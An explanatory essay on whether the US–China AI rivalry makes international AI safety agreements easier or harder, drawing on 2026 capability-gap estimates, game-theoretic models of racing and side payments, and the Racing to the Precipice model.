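# Does AI Competition with China Help or Hinder International AI Agreements?

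## The question, the main concepts and the state of the competition

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers and company executives have proposed international agreements to limit the dangers of these systems, from help with cyberattacks to the loss of human control over machines more intelligent than people. The more demanding proposals call for restraint, meaning that each party gives up some speed or capability for safety. The two countries whose consent matters most are also rivals in trade, technology and military power, and writers disagree about whether that rivalry makes an agreement easier or harder to reach.

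One answer is that a close contest helps. If neither country is far ahead, both would give up about the same amount by slowing down (the condition of even costs), and neither can expect to win outright by refusing an agreement. A country with a long lead would have more to give up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken nearly the opposite view. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that he said during President Trump's 2026 summit in China that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States held the lead.

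The other answer is that racing hinders agreement. Each government fears that its rival will use any pause to get ahead, so each keeps racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would also draw time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it much harder for the two countries to work together on the research that both need.

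### Three meanings of "race"

People on both sides of this argument often use the word "race" to mean different things. It can mean a small capability gap, where the leader's best systems are only a few months ahead of the follower's. It can mean a racing posture, a government's or company's policy of putting speed ahead of caution to beat a rival. It can also mean a race narrative, the public claim that two countries are in a contest that one of them will win.

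The capability gap, the race narrative and government policy do not always match, as December 2025 shows. The gap was moderate. Since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four, on an index that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many separate tests. The race narrative was strong. The White House had titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Trump had declared in July that America would win. Yet on 9 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). A government that put victory first would be unlikely to sell its rival highly capable AI chips, and Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. Evidence that a small gap helps bargaining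 would therefore not show that a strong race narrative does, or vice versa.

### Kinds of agreement

"An AI agreement" can also mean very different things. In rising order of how much they demand of the parties, the main kinds are these:

- A channel for reporting incidents. Each government tells the other quickly when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. This costs almost no speed, and the US–China dialogue of 2026 belongs near this end of the scale.
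- A shared norm. Both governments declare that they will not do a certain thing, usually without inspections. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents pledged to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- An exchange of testing methods. Governments share the ways in which they measure dangerous abilities, or test a model together. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in July 2026 with a Chinese model, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They are allies, however. A precedent between rivals is the Cold War decision of the United States to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
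- Verified limits on training. The parties cap what they build, for instance by the amount of computing power that goes into one model, and each accepts enough monitoring for the other to check.
- A pause. The parties halt capability research altogether, while safety research continues.

A finding about one kind of agreement may not hold for another. A country gains little by ignoring an incident channel, but it may gain months by secretly training during a pause. R. David Edelman, writing in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, points out that the 2024 nuclear pledge followed long unofficial talks among experts, at a time when the two governments had almost no formal engagement. Deep mistrust therefore did not prevent a norm in that case. But the pledge did not require either side to give up a capability it wanted or to admit inspectors, and a limit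 on training would require both concessions. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build very powerful systems on widely available hardware, which a cap on large computing projects would miss.

### Four concepts for thinking about rivals

Four ideas from game theory and international relations recur in this debate. Each can be explained using two countries that choose between restraint and racing.

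In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both race, and worst if it alone holds back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Reassurance alone cannot fix this. The payoffs have to change, for example through inspections with a penalty for cheating.

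A stag hunt differs only in that each country's best outcome is mutual restraint, which it prefers even to racing alone. The United States and China will then each hold back if confident that the other will, so the obstacle is doubt about the other side. The name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

A security dilemma arises when steps that one rival takes to defend itself look threatening to the other. If the United States speeds up AI development because it fears that China is racing, China may see a threat and speed up too, leaving both less safe even though neither wanted a race.

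Relative gains are how much more or less a state gains than its rival. An agreement that benefits both countries can still fail if one of them expects the other to benefit more. For example, if mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0, the game is a stag hunt. If each government then accounts for relative gains by subtracting half of its rival's payoff from its own, the payoffs become 2, 3, 1 and −1.5, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

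Writers disagree about which game the two countries are playing. Babic and Wong argue that it is a stag hunt, because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. For example, anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. Their argument is persuasive for commerce and science, but less persuasive for military advantage, which one side holds only at the other's expense. The writers who most fear a race are thinking of military advantage.

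### How far apart the two countries are

Evaluators usually state the gap in months, counting from when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. The most recent figures, from late November 2026, are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This 18-point gap is not comparable with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks in a way that set Chinese models back slightly. The Tom's Hardware article also reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between two slightly older models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. In another estimate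 from late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

Estimates from earlier in the year fall in much the same range:

- CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, roughly matched an American model of December 2025 overall and one of February 2026 on cyber tasks. That makes lags of about six and four months.
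- UK AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, against six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the figures.
- Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This is often quoted as the gap between the two countries, which it is not quite. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some American developers release open weights and some Chinese ones do not.

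Other sources report almost no gap. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in 2026, although only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese.

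These percentages can be reconciled with the lags in months, because scores bunch together on a test that every strong model nearly aces. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test that required rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 78.0%. The second kind of test is a better guide to the frontier, partly because developers cannot have trained their models on it. CAISI is a US government body, though, and not every measure shows the same trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's chart from the spring, on which the gap widens, with the Artificial Analysis index, on which it had held roughly steady. A lag of four to nine months seems well supported for 2026, but whether it is growing or shrinking depends on the test and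 the month.

Headlines about the competition can shift much more than measured capabilities do. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American systems in a ranking of front-end coding. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint test. In one task, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of the 41 cases, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models. Both reports could be accurate, since coding for websites and breaking into software are different skills.

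The published figures also leave out unreleased models. Chinese developers probably release a model within days of finishing it, while American developers often wait months, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues, so the gap between the companies' best internal systems is likely to be wider than the public one. Test scores do not measure military use or how widely firms and governments have adopted the technology.

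More importantly for an agreement, none of these figures measures how long China would need to overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. That may understate how much American companies could slow down before being overtaken. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of the developers deny it. To the extent that the charge is true, Chinese developers would have less to copy once American companies stopped advancing, and a six-month lag would take longer than six months to close.

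Nobody has settled how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, put the question to people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before slowing down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer.

The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's in late 2026. A national total does not show how much any one developer can use for training. It can also mislead about how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because they have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, a route that the US Department of Commerce has recently narrowed. The chips differ by a similar order. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) in a low-precision format,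 and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 for running models. The race is therefore close in what the two countries' public models can do, but not in the resources behind them.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Several scholars doubt that China's government is trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, though much of the American debate assumes it is. AGI means AI that matches capable humans at most mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no public sign in China's words or actions that it means to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated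 actors", many of them in the technology industry.

Gregory Kulacki (2025) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reaches a similar view in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, drawing on a meeting in Tokyo. He reports a Chinese university expert as saying that AGI does not drive Communist Party policy, and that most Chinese firms want products that earn money soon, above all in robotics and manufacturing. This account rests on one unnamed person, and Kulacki adds that the big Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI.

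The evidence on the other side is also mostly indirect. Ryan Hass, who himself rejects the race framing, writes in the Brookings collection that China will not accept second place, can direct immense state resources to AI, and has leading laboratories that will move towards AGI in parallel with the American ones. Rendall and colleagues cite as a contrary source an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

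Part of the disagreement is about who "China" refers to. The ambitions of a few companies are fairly clear, but the intentions of the leadership, which would sign any agreement, are not. The shortage of chips makes those intentions harder to read. One would expect a government with no interest in superintelligence to favor cheap, efficient models and practical uses, but one would expect the same from a government that wants superintelligence and lacks the computing power to pursue it. China's aims could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the race narrative takes hold, China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now.

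## The argument that a close race makes agreement easier

The argument that a close race helps is about the capability gap alone. In steps, it runs:

1. A state signs an agreement only if it expects to be better off inside it than outside it. This is the participation condition.
2. If both states pause, the leader gives up more than the follower, because the leader had the better chance of winning.
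3. The narrower the gap, the more even the costs.
4. So a close race makes it more likely that both states will sign.

Uneven burdens matter mainly when an agreement is demanding. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, and a government is unlikely to refuse a deal over a difference of that size. But a pause or a tight cap on training could deprive the leading country of much of what it hopes to win.

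### Who has made the argument

Goldstein and Salib (2025) state the conclusion most clearly in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, written after DeepSeek released r1. Many Americans took the model as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, that was a reason to cooperate instead: "the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a truce".

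They illustrate this with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead of the opponent may reasonably choose to race. Two runners who start level should cancel the race if they can.

This argument reaches step 4 without using steps 2 and 3. Goldstein and Salib look at how likely each side is to lose, rather than what each would give up by pausing. As the gap narrows, the leader has to take defeat seriously, so racing is worth less to it on average and the possible results are more extreme. A government that dislikes risk will then prefer a safe draw.

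Their second reason concerns what they call momentum. In a race with momentum, each step ahead is worth more than the one before, as when a lead in AI speeds up economic growth and the growth pays for more AI. The side that is ahead then has good reason to keep racing. But two rivals who are nearly level gain little from one more step, and each can cancel the other's step by matching it.

Step 2 has its own advocates. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, a supporter of a pause says that the Chinese are losing the race, "so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state with a high enough chance of winning may not want to join a treaty. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contain and verify* suggests that the contest might stop being zero-sum when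 "neither side has a gross advantage".

Step 3 is a reconstruction of what must be true for step 2 to lead to step 4, and it has no named proponent in this form. Finke (2026) comes close in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writing that signatories' incentives "may depend sensitively on the gap", but does not claim that a smaller gap makes signing more likely.

### A worked example

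Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is worth 5 to each side because it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

| | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Leader's net result | Follower's net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 8 | 1 | −3 | +4 | Leader refuses |
| Narrow gap | 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Both sign |

Both sides would gain from the first deal if the follower also gave the leader a side payment worth more than 3 but less than 4. With a payment of 3.5, each would gain 0.5, as in the narrow race.

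The costs add up to 9 in both rows, so the agreement produces a total gain of 1 whether the gap is wide or narrow. Narrowing the gap only spreads the costs more evenly, so that nobody needs to be paid to agree. The even-costs argument is therefore much weaker if rivals can easily compensate each other.

Aarne and Petrie offer a less arbitrary version. Their subject is a proposed technology that would let AI chips prove what their owners have done with them, and an appendix asks when two powers would stay in a treaty built on it. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state's expected value from racing is then

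U × (1 − p) × q

where U is the value of winning, p the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the state's chance of winning if it does not. The state prefers the agreement when the result is below 1.

Aarne and Petrie take U = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as reasonable values. In an even race, with q = 0.5, racing is worth 0.675 to each side, so both sign. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower, so the leader refuses. The leader's break-even point is about 74%. They say that even an 80% favorite might join under plausible assumptions, and the formula supports this if the danger is greater. With p = 0.2, racing is worth only 0.96 to the leader. Fear of catastrophe can therefore lead the leader to sign even when the race is not close.

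Aarne and Petrie also note that the follower could offer concessions to bring a reluctant leader in. By their numbers, the leader would need concessions worth a little more than 0.08, far less than the 0.73 the follower would gain from a deal. However, the model probably makes agreement look too easy, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. They concede that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes racing less frightening than the model implies.

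### What could serve as payment

In both calculations the follower pays the leader, which today would mean China paying the United States. Most payments that writers on AI discuss would go from the United States to China.

One of these is access to models, which China would receive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe such a deal in a hypothetical story. An American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can automate almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to reach superintelligence, and threatens war unless they stop. The two sides then enter a mostly one-directional agreement, under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. China might also get the previous generation of models, or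 a direct share of American economic growth, without giving anything comparable in return.

Here the leader slows down and pays as well. It signs because the threat has made refusing so dangerous. In the illustrative example, a threat that would leave the leader worse off by more than 3 has the same effect as a payment of more than 3. Scher and Thiergart present the story as plausible, not as a forecast. But it shows that a wide gap can produce an agreement if the follower has nuclear weapons and is frightened enough. Neither supporters nor critics of the even-costs argument usually account for this possibility.

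In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. They explain why offering money instead would often fail. If the leader pays in instalments, both sides can foresee that the payments will stop once the leader is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

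That reasoning is persuasive, but the concession works because it limits the leader's lead, and the current American government does not want to give up that lead. The American broadcaster VOA reports that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the country's technological lead with China.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory in which the two countries would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. A proposal in Lawfare calls such a laboratory OpenSeek and would have it train one base model, then produce an American and a Chinese version. Equal shares suit two countries that contribute about the same amount. If the United States contributed better models and far more computing power, the same terms would amount to a large payment from the leader to the follower, on top of whatever the leader gave up by not racing. The idea therefore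 fits the close race that Goldstein and Salib had in mind much better than a lopsided one.

The United States could also offer China chips in exchange for restraint, but they would increase China's capacity to cheat later. When Trump approved the H200 sales, he announced a fee but no condition of restraint in AI development. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, explains that an administration that wants to win might do this because it hopes to spread American AI infrastructure as widely as possible, even to Chinese users, and expects to keep leverage that way. But a government that already sells chips for commercial reasons has less to offer in a negotiation over safety.

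Trade terms are the most likely thing China could offer the United States. Werbach points to the deal to transfer TikTok to American control, which Beijing had earlier ruled out. The deal suggests that China will trade commercial assets when the terms are right, but it leaves open whether Washington would accept them in return for slowing down in AI. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would probably not slow down for any tariff cut, while one that sees AI mainly as an industry might settle for ordinary concessions.

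Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Fox News that the United States has no leverage over commercial AI in China, and that American companies are inclined to trade any leverage they have for access to the Chinese market. That access might satisfy the companies without compensating the U.S. government, which would have to sign any agreement.

### Where the premises are weak

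Step 2 is weaker than it looks. A mutual pause stops both countries where they stand, so the leader stays ahead and the follower gives up its hope of catching up. The leader loses more than the follower only if it would otherwise have extended its lead or won outright, or if its lead would erode during the pause.

The last of these depends on how fast knowledge spreads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead, which is different from the lag between the two countries' models. A leader with a long catch-up time has little to fear if its knowledge leaks slowly. So how much each government stands to lose from a pause depends on what it thinks would happen without one.

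Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on AI cooperation. He made the point at a panel that VOA reported on in October 2026. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he saw some value in dialogue for building confidence.

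In the illustrative example, what the follower gives up by agreeing rises from 1 to 4.5 as the gap closes. If the follower comes to expect victory, that figure may pass 5, and it will refuse for the same reason that the leader refused before. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* assumes that China knows it is losing, while McGuire assumes that China thinks it might win. Neither offers much evidence about what Chinese leaders believe, although which assumption is right matters more than a difference of a month or two on a capability index.

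Optimism on both sides would be worse still, since a narrow gap helps only if both governments recognize it as narrow. If two countries are level but each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, racing seems to be worth 1.08 to each of them on Aarne and Petrie's numbers, and both refuse an agreement. At least one must be wrong, but a side payment won't help because each would want to receive it. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

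An agreement could burden one country more than the other even if there were no gap between them. One country might value frontier AI more than the other does. Some scholars who doubt that China is racing believe its government mainly wants robots and useful products. If so, it would give up relatively little by halting superintelligence research, whatever the gap. Inspection could also be uneven. In Scher and Thiergart's story, monitoring falls mostly on the United States because that is where the computing power is. A country with more large data centers has more sites to open to inspectors, and better methods give it more to hide from them. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still face the heavier burden on both counts.

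A close race also gives each country more reason to care how much the other gains, because a small shift can decide which is ahead. In the narrow-gap example, both would still accept a perfectly even deal, since each is left with +0.25 after subtracting half of its rival's gain from its own. But if the costs are slightly uneven, at 4.2 and 4.8, the net gains are +0.8 and +0.2, and the same subtraction leaves the second country at −0.2, so it refuses. A close race may therefore give negotiators more even costs to start from but make them less tolerant of any remaining unevenness.

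In their momentum argument, Goldstein and Salib assume that small leads are worth little and large leads a great deal. Stafford and Trager compare the race for transformative AI with the race for the first nuclear weapon, in which nearly having a weapon is of little use but having one changes everything. If AI has a similar threshold, a little extra effort does most to decide the winner when the race is level, so a close race could make agreement harder. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in a formal model that states which learn they are close in capability cut safety drastically to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find that near-parity favors a mutual race, unless the states' fear of losing control outweighs the temptation to race. The value of a truce in a close race therefore depends a good deal on how the payoff changes with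 the size of a lead, which nobody yet knows.

Gordon Chang, a critic of China at the Gatestone Institute, objects to an agreement on other grounds. In an article that Fox News published after the November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, he argued that the United States had little to gain because it had a clear advantage. He also argued that China would speed up and catch up while giving little in return. Much of this objection is step 2, used to argue that the leader should refuse, and it should weaken as the gap narrows.

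His other objections would apply whatever the size of the gap. He thinks a deal would be unenforceable because neither country would allow the necessary monitoring of its military software. He also expects companies to treat a deal as proof that cooperation with China is safe, so that technology flows to the side that lacks it. And he worries about losing particular military uses, such as AI for targeting conventional weapons. Werbach is far more hopeful about cooperation, but he partly agrees, saying that neither country is likely to give up dangerous uses of AI that have military or intelligence value.

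### The case for a large lead

Others think a large lead is a better basis for safety and for any worthwhile agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. In a tight race, he says, each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would expect the other to do the same.

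A leader can instead use part of its lead for safety. It might put more computing power into safety research, or slow down for six months at a critical moment. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for this, but a two-year lead could leave enough. He would then have the United States use its position to enforce safety norms on everyone else. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the leading powers offered help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the bargain.

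Some versions of the idea rely on threats, others on rewards. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposes that the United States ensure that nobody builds superintelligence, and says the country could stop China alone if necessary. Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, would combine "robust military superiority" with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support a democratic coalition. Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that the American lead made a safety protocol possible is similar, although a protocol requires much less than the restraint Aschenbrenner has in mind.

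This view explains how a leader could act safely without trusting anyone, but a leader that could safely accept an agreement might not want one. As Scher and Thiergart say, a leader that can slow down alone has less need of a treaty. If strong export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, Washington could govern frontier AI through domestic rules instead of an agreement, at least for a while.

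The short US lead is also a problem. Most estimates for 2026 put it at four to nine months, so a six-month delay like the one Aschenbrenner describes could use up most or all of it, unless China would need much longer than the current lag to catch up. The US could build a longer lead first, but the people in Washington whom Zilan Qian asked could not say how long it would have to be.

Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, replied to Aschenbrenner that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. Other critics focus on the period when the leader is trying to pull away. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win such a race, and that it might not be the United States. They add that fear of a shifting balance of power could make both sides quick to strike in a crisis, even if neither could destroy the other's nuclear forces.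 Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that a country that expects its rival to leap ahead may prefer a war now to a war later. Aschenbrenner's nuclear precedent does not resolve this worry, since non-proliferation mostly bound countries that had no nuclear weapons, and China has them.

In Stafford and Trager's model, each camp may be right under different conditions. When small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind, much as the lead-first camp supposes. When those advances are valuable and the stakes of finishing first are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. The second case looks more like 2026, because AI is already a large industry and both governments treat it as a source of power. But when the rewards for winning are high, the gap in the model can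 also be too small for a deal. The model also does not convert its gaps into months of lag.

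## The argument that racing makes restraint harder, and the models behind it

The opposing argument is more about what governments do and say when they race than how close they are. Once two governments put speed first, each has reasons to accept dangers it would refuse if it were alone, and those reasons also make it reluctant to sign an agreement or keep one. Several formal models support this view. Their results differ on whether a narrow gap makes the problem worse, and many of them depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be.

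### How racing works against restraint

Safety work takes time, so developers who skip it may finish first. Rendall and colleagues add that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe. If any of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could train a frontier model today, so the number of developers who matter is much smaller. Competition also discourages precautions that take little time or money much less than it discourages a pause.

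A government that fears losing a race will accept larger risks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it stops, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it regards being at China's mercy as no better than losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then go ahead, because going ahead carries a 10% chance of ruin and stopping carries a 20% chance. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would stop.

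Racing also encourages secrecy. American and Chinese researchers can hardly compare ways of controlling a system that their governments treat as a military secret. Secrecy also hinders inspections. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to threaten a state's security. A government has more to hide from inspectors when it relies more on AI for military advantage.

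Secrecy might not protect the leader either. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal the results of an American superintelligence project, it will keep pace, and if it can't, it may attack the project before it is finished. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but the race would then be too close for either country to spare time for safety.

Safety research is probably the easiest thing to exempt from secrecy. Rendall and colleagues argue that each government has a reason to share what it learns about preventing loss of control of a superintelligence, because neither wants the other to lose control of one. They think joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. The exemption has limits, though, because a method that makes an AI system do what its developers want can also make it a better weapon.

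The race narrative affects politics more than it affects laboratories. If one country must win, slowing down seems to help the other. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good objection to one country stopping alone but a poor one to both stopping together, and the race narrative makes it easy to confuse the two.

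The narrative could also bring about the race it describes. If prominent Americans announce that their country must win and then dominate, Chinese leaders, unable to tell how much of this is talk, would speed up as a precaution. Americans would then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right to race.

The American announcements are easy to find. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei coupled his call for military superiority with the hope of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a threat. The American Enterprise Institute's use of Alibaba's plan is an example of the last stage.

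There is much less evidence for the middle stage, in which American talk makes China speed up. Rendall and colleagues, who draw heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, raise it only as a possibility. If China did speed up, American chip controls or ordinary commercial ambition might explain it equally well. The claim that the narrative is self-fulfilling is therefore plausible but unproven. Their argument is stronger when they compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. They accept that some people spreading the story probably believe it.

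### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the first two of these pressures into a model, which a journal published in 2016 and on which later work has built. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
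- A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

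Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level that is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses s, a follower that undercuts it will win with a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also what winning is worth to it. A follower that accepts defeat gets s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's victory. The two amounts are equal when

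s = Δ / e

If the leader took more care than this, the follower would win by taking less care than the leader. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ / e is 1 or more.

| | Wide lead (Δ = 0.8) | Narrow lead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1) | Safety 0.8, 20% risk of disaster | Safety 0.2, 80% risk |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5) | Safety 1, no risk | Safety 0.4, 60% risk |

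With full enmity, narrowing the lead from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk when the lead is 0.8 but leaves a 60% risk when it is 0.2. The model measures the lead on the same scale as safety, so we can't tell whether a six-month lag is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

A race usually becomes more dangerous as more teams join. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and each has full enmity towards the others, two teams can both choose complete safety under conditions in which five teams would choose a safety level of only 0.4 out of 1. Several AI companies are competing within each country, so a deal between Washington and Beijing that left those companies racing one another would remove only part of the pressure.

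The most surprising result is that information can raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

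| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If a team does not know where it stands, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning only slightly, and it runs the extra risk even when it would have won anyway. If it learns that it is just behind, a small cut could win the race. The leader knows this and cuts safety too. In both rows, teams are safest when they know no one's position, including their own. But in the second row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, they are safer knowing every team's position than knowing only their own.

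Governments should be cautious about applying this to AI. Published test scores give each side some idea of where the other stands, which on this model could make both less careful. But hiding the scores could make an agreement harder, because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy can interfere with the trust it needs.

These results depend on the assumptions that teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, and that they consider a disaster at least as bad as a rival's victory. At full enmity, they consider the two equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster to defeat, but leave them out of the model. A government that fears extinction much more than defeat would count as having low enmity in this model, and would cut safety less.

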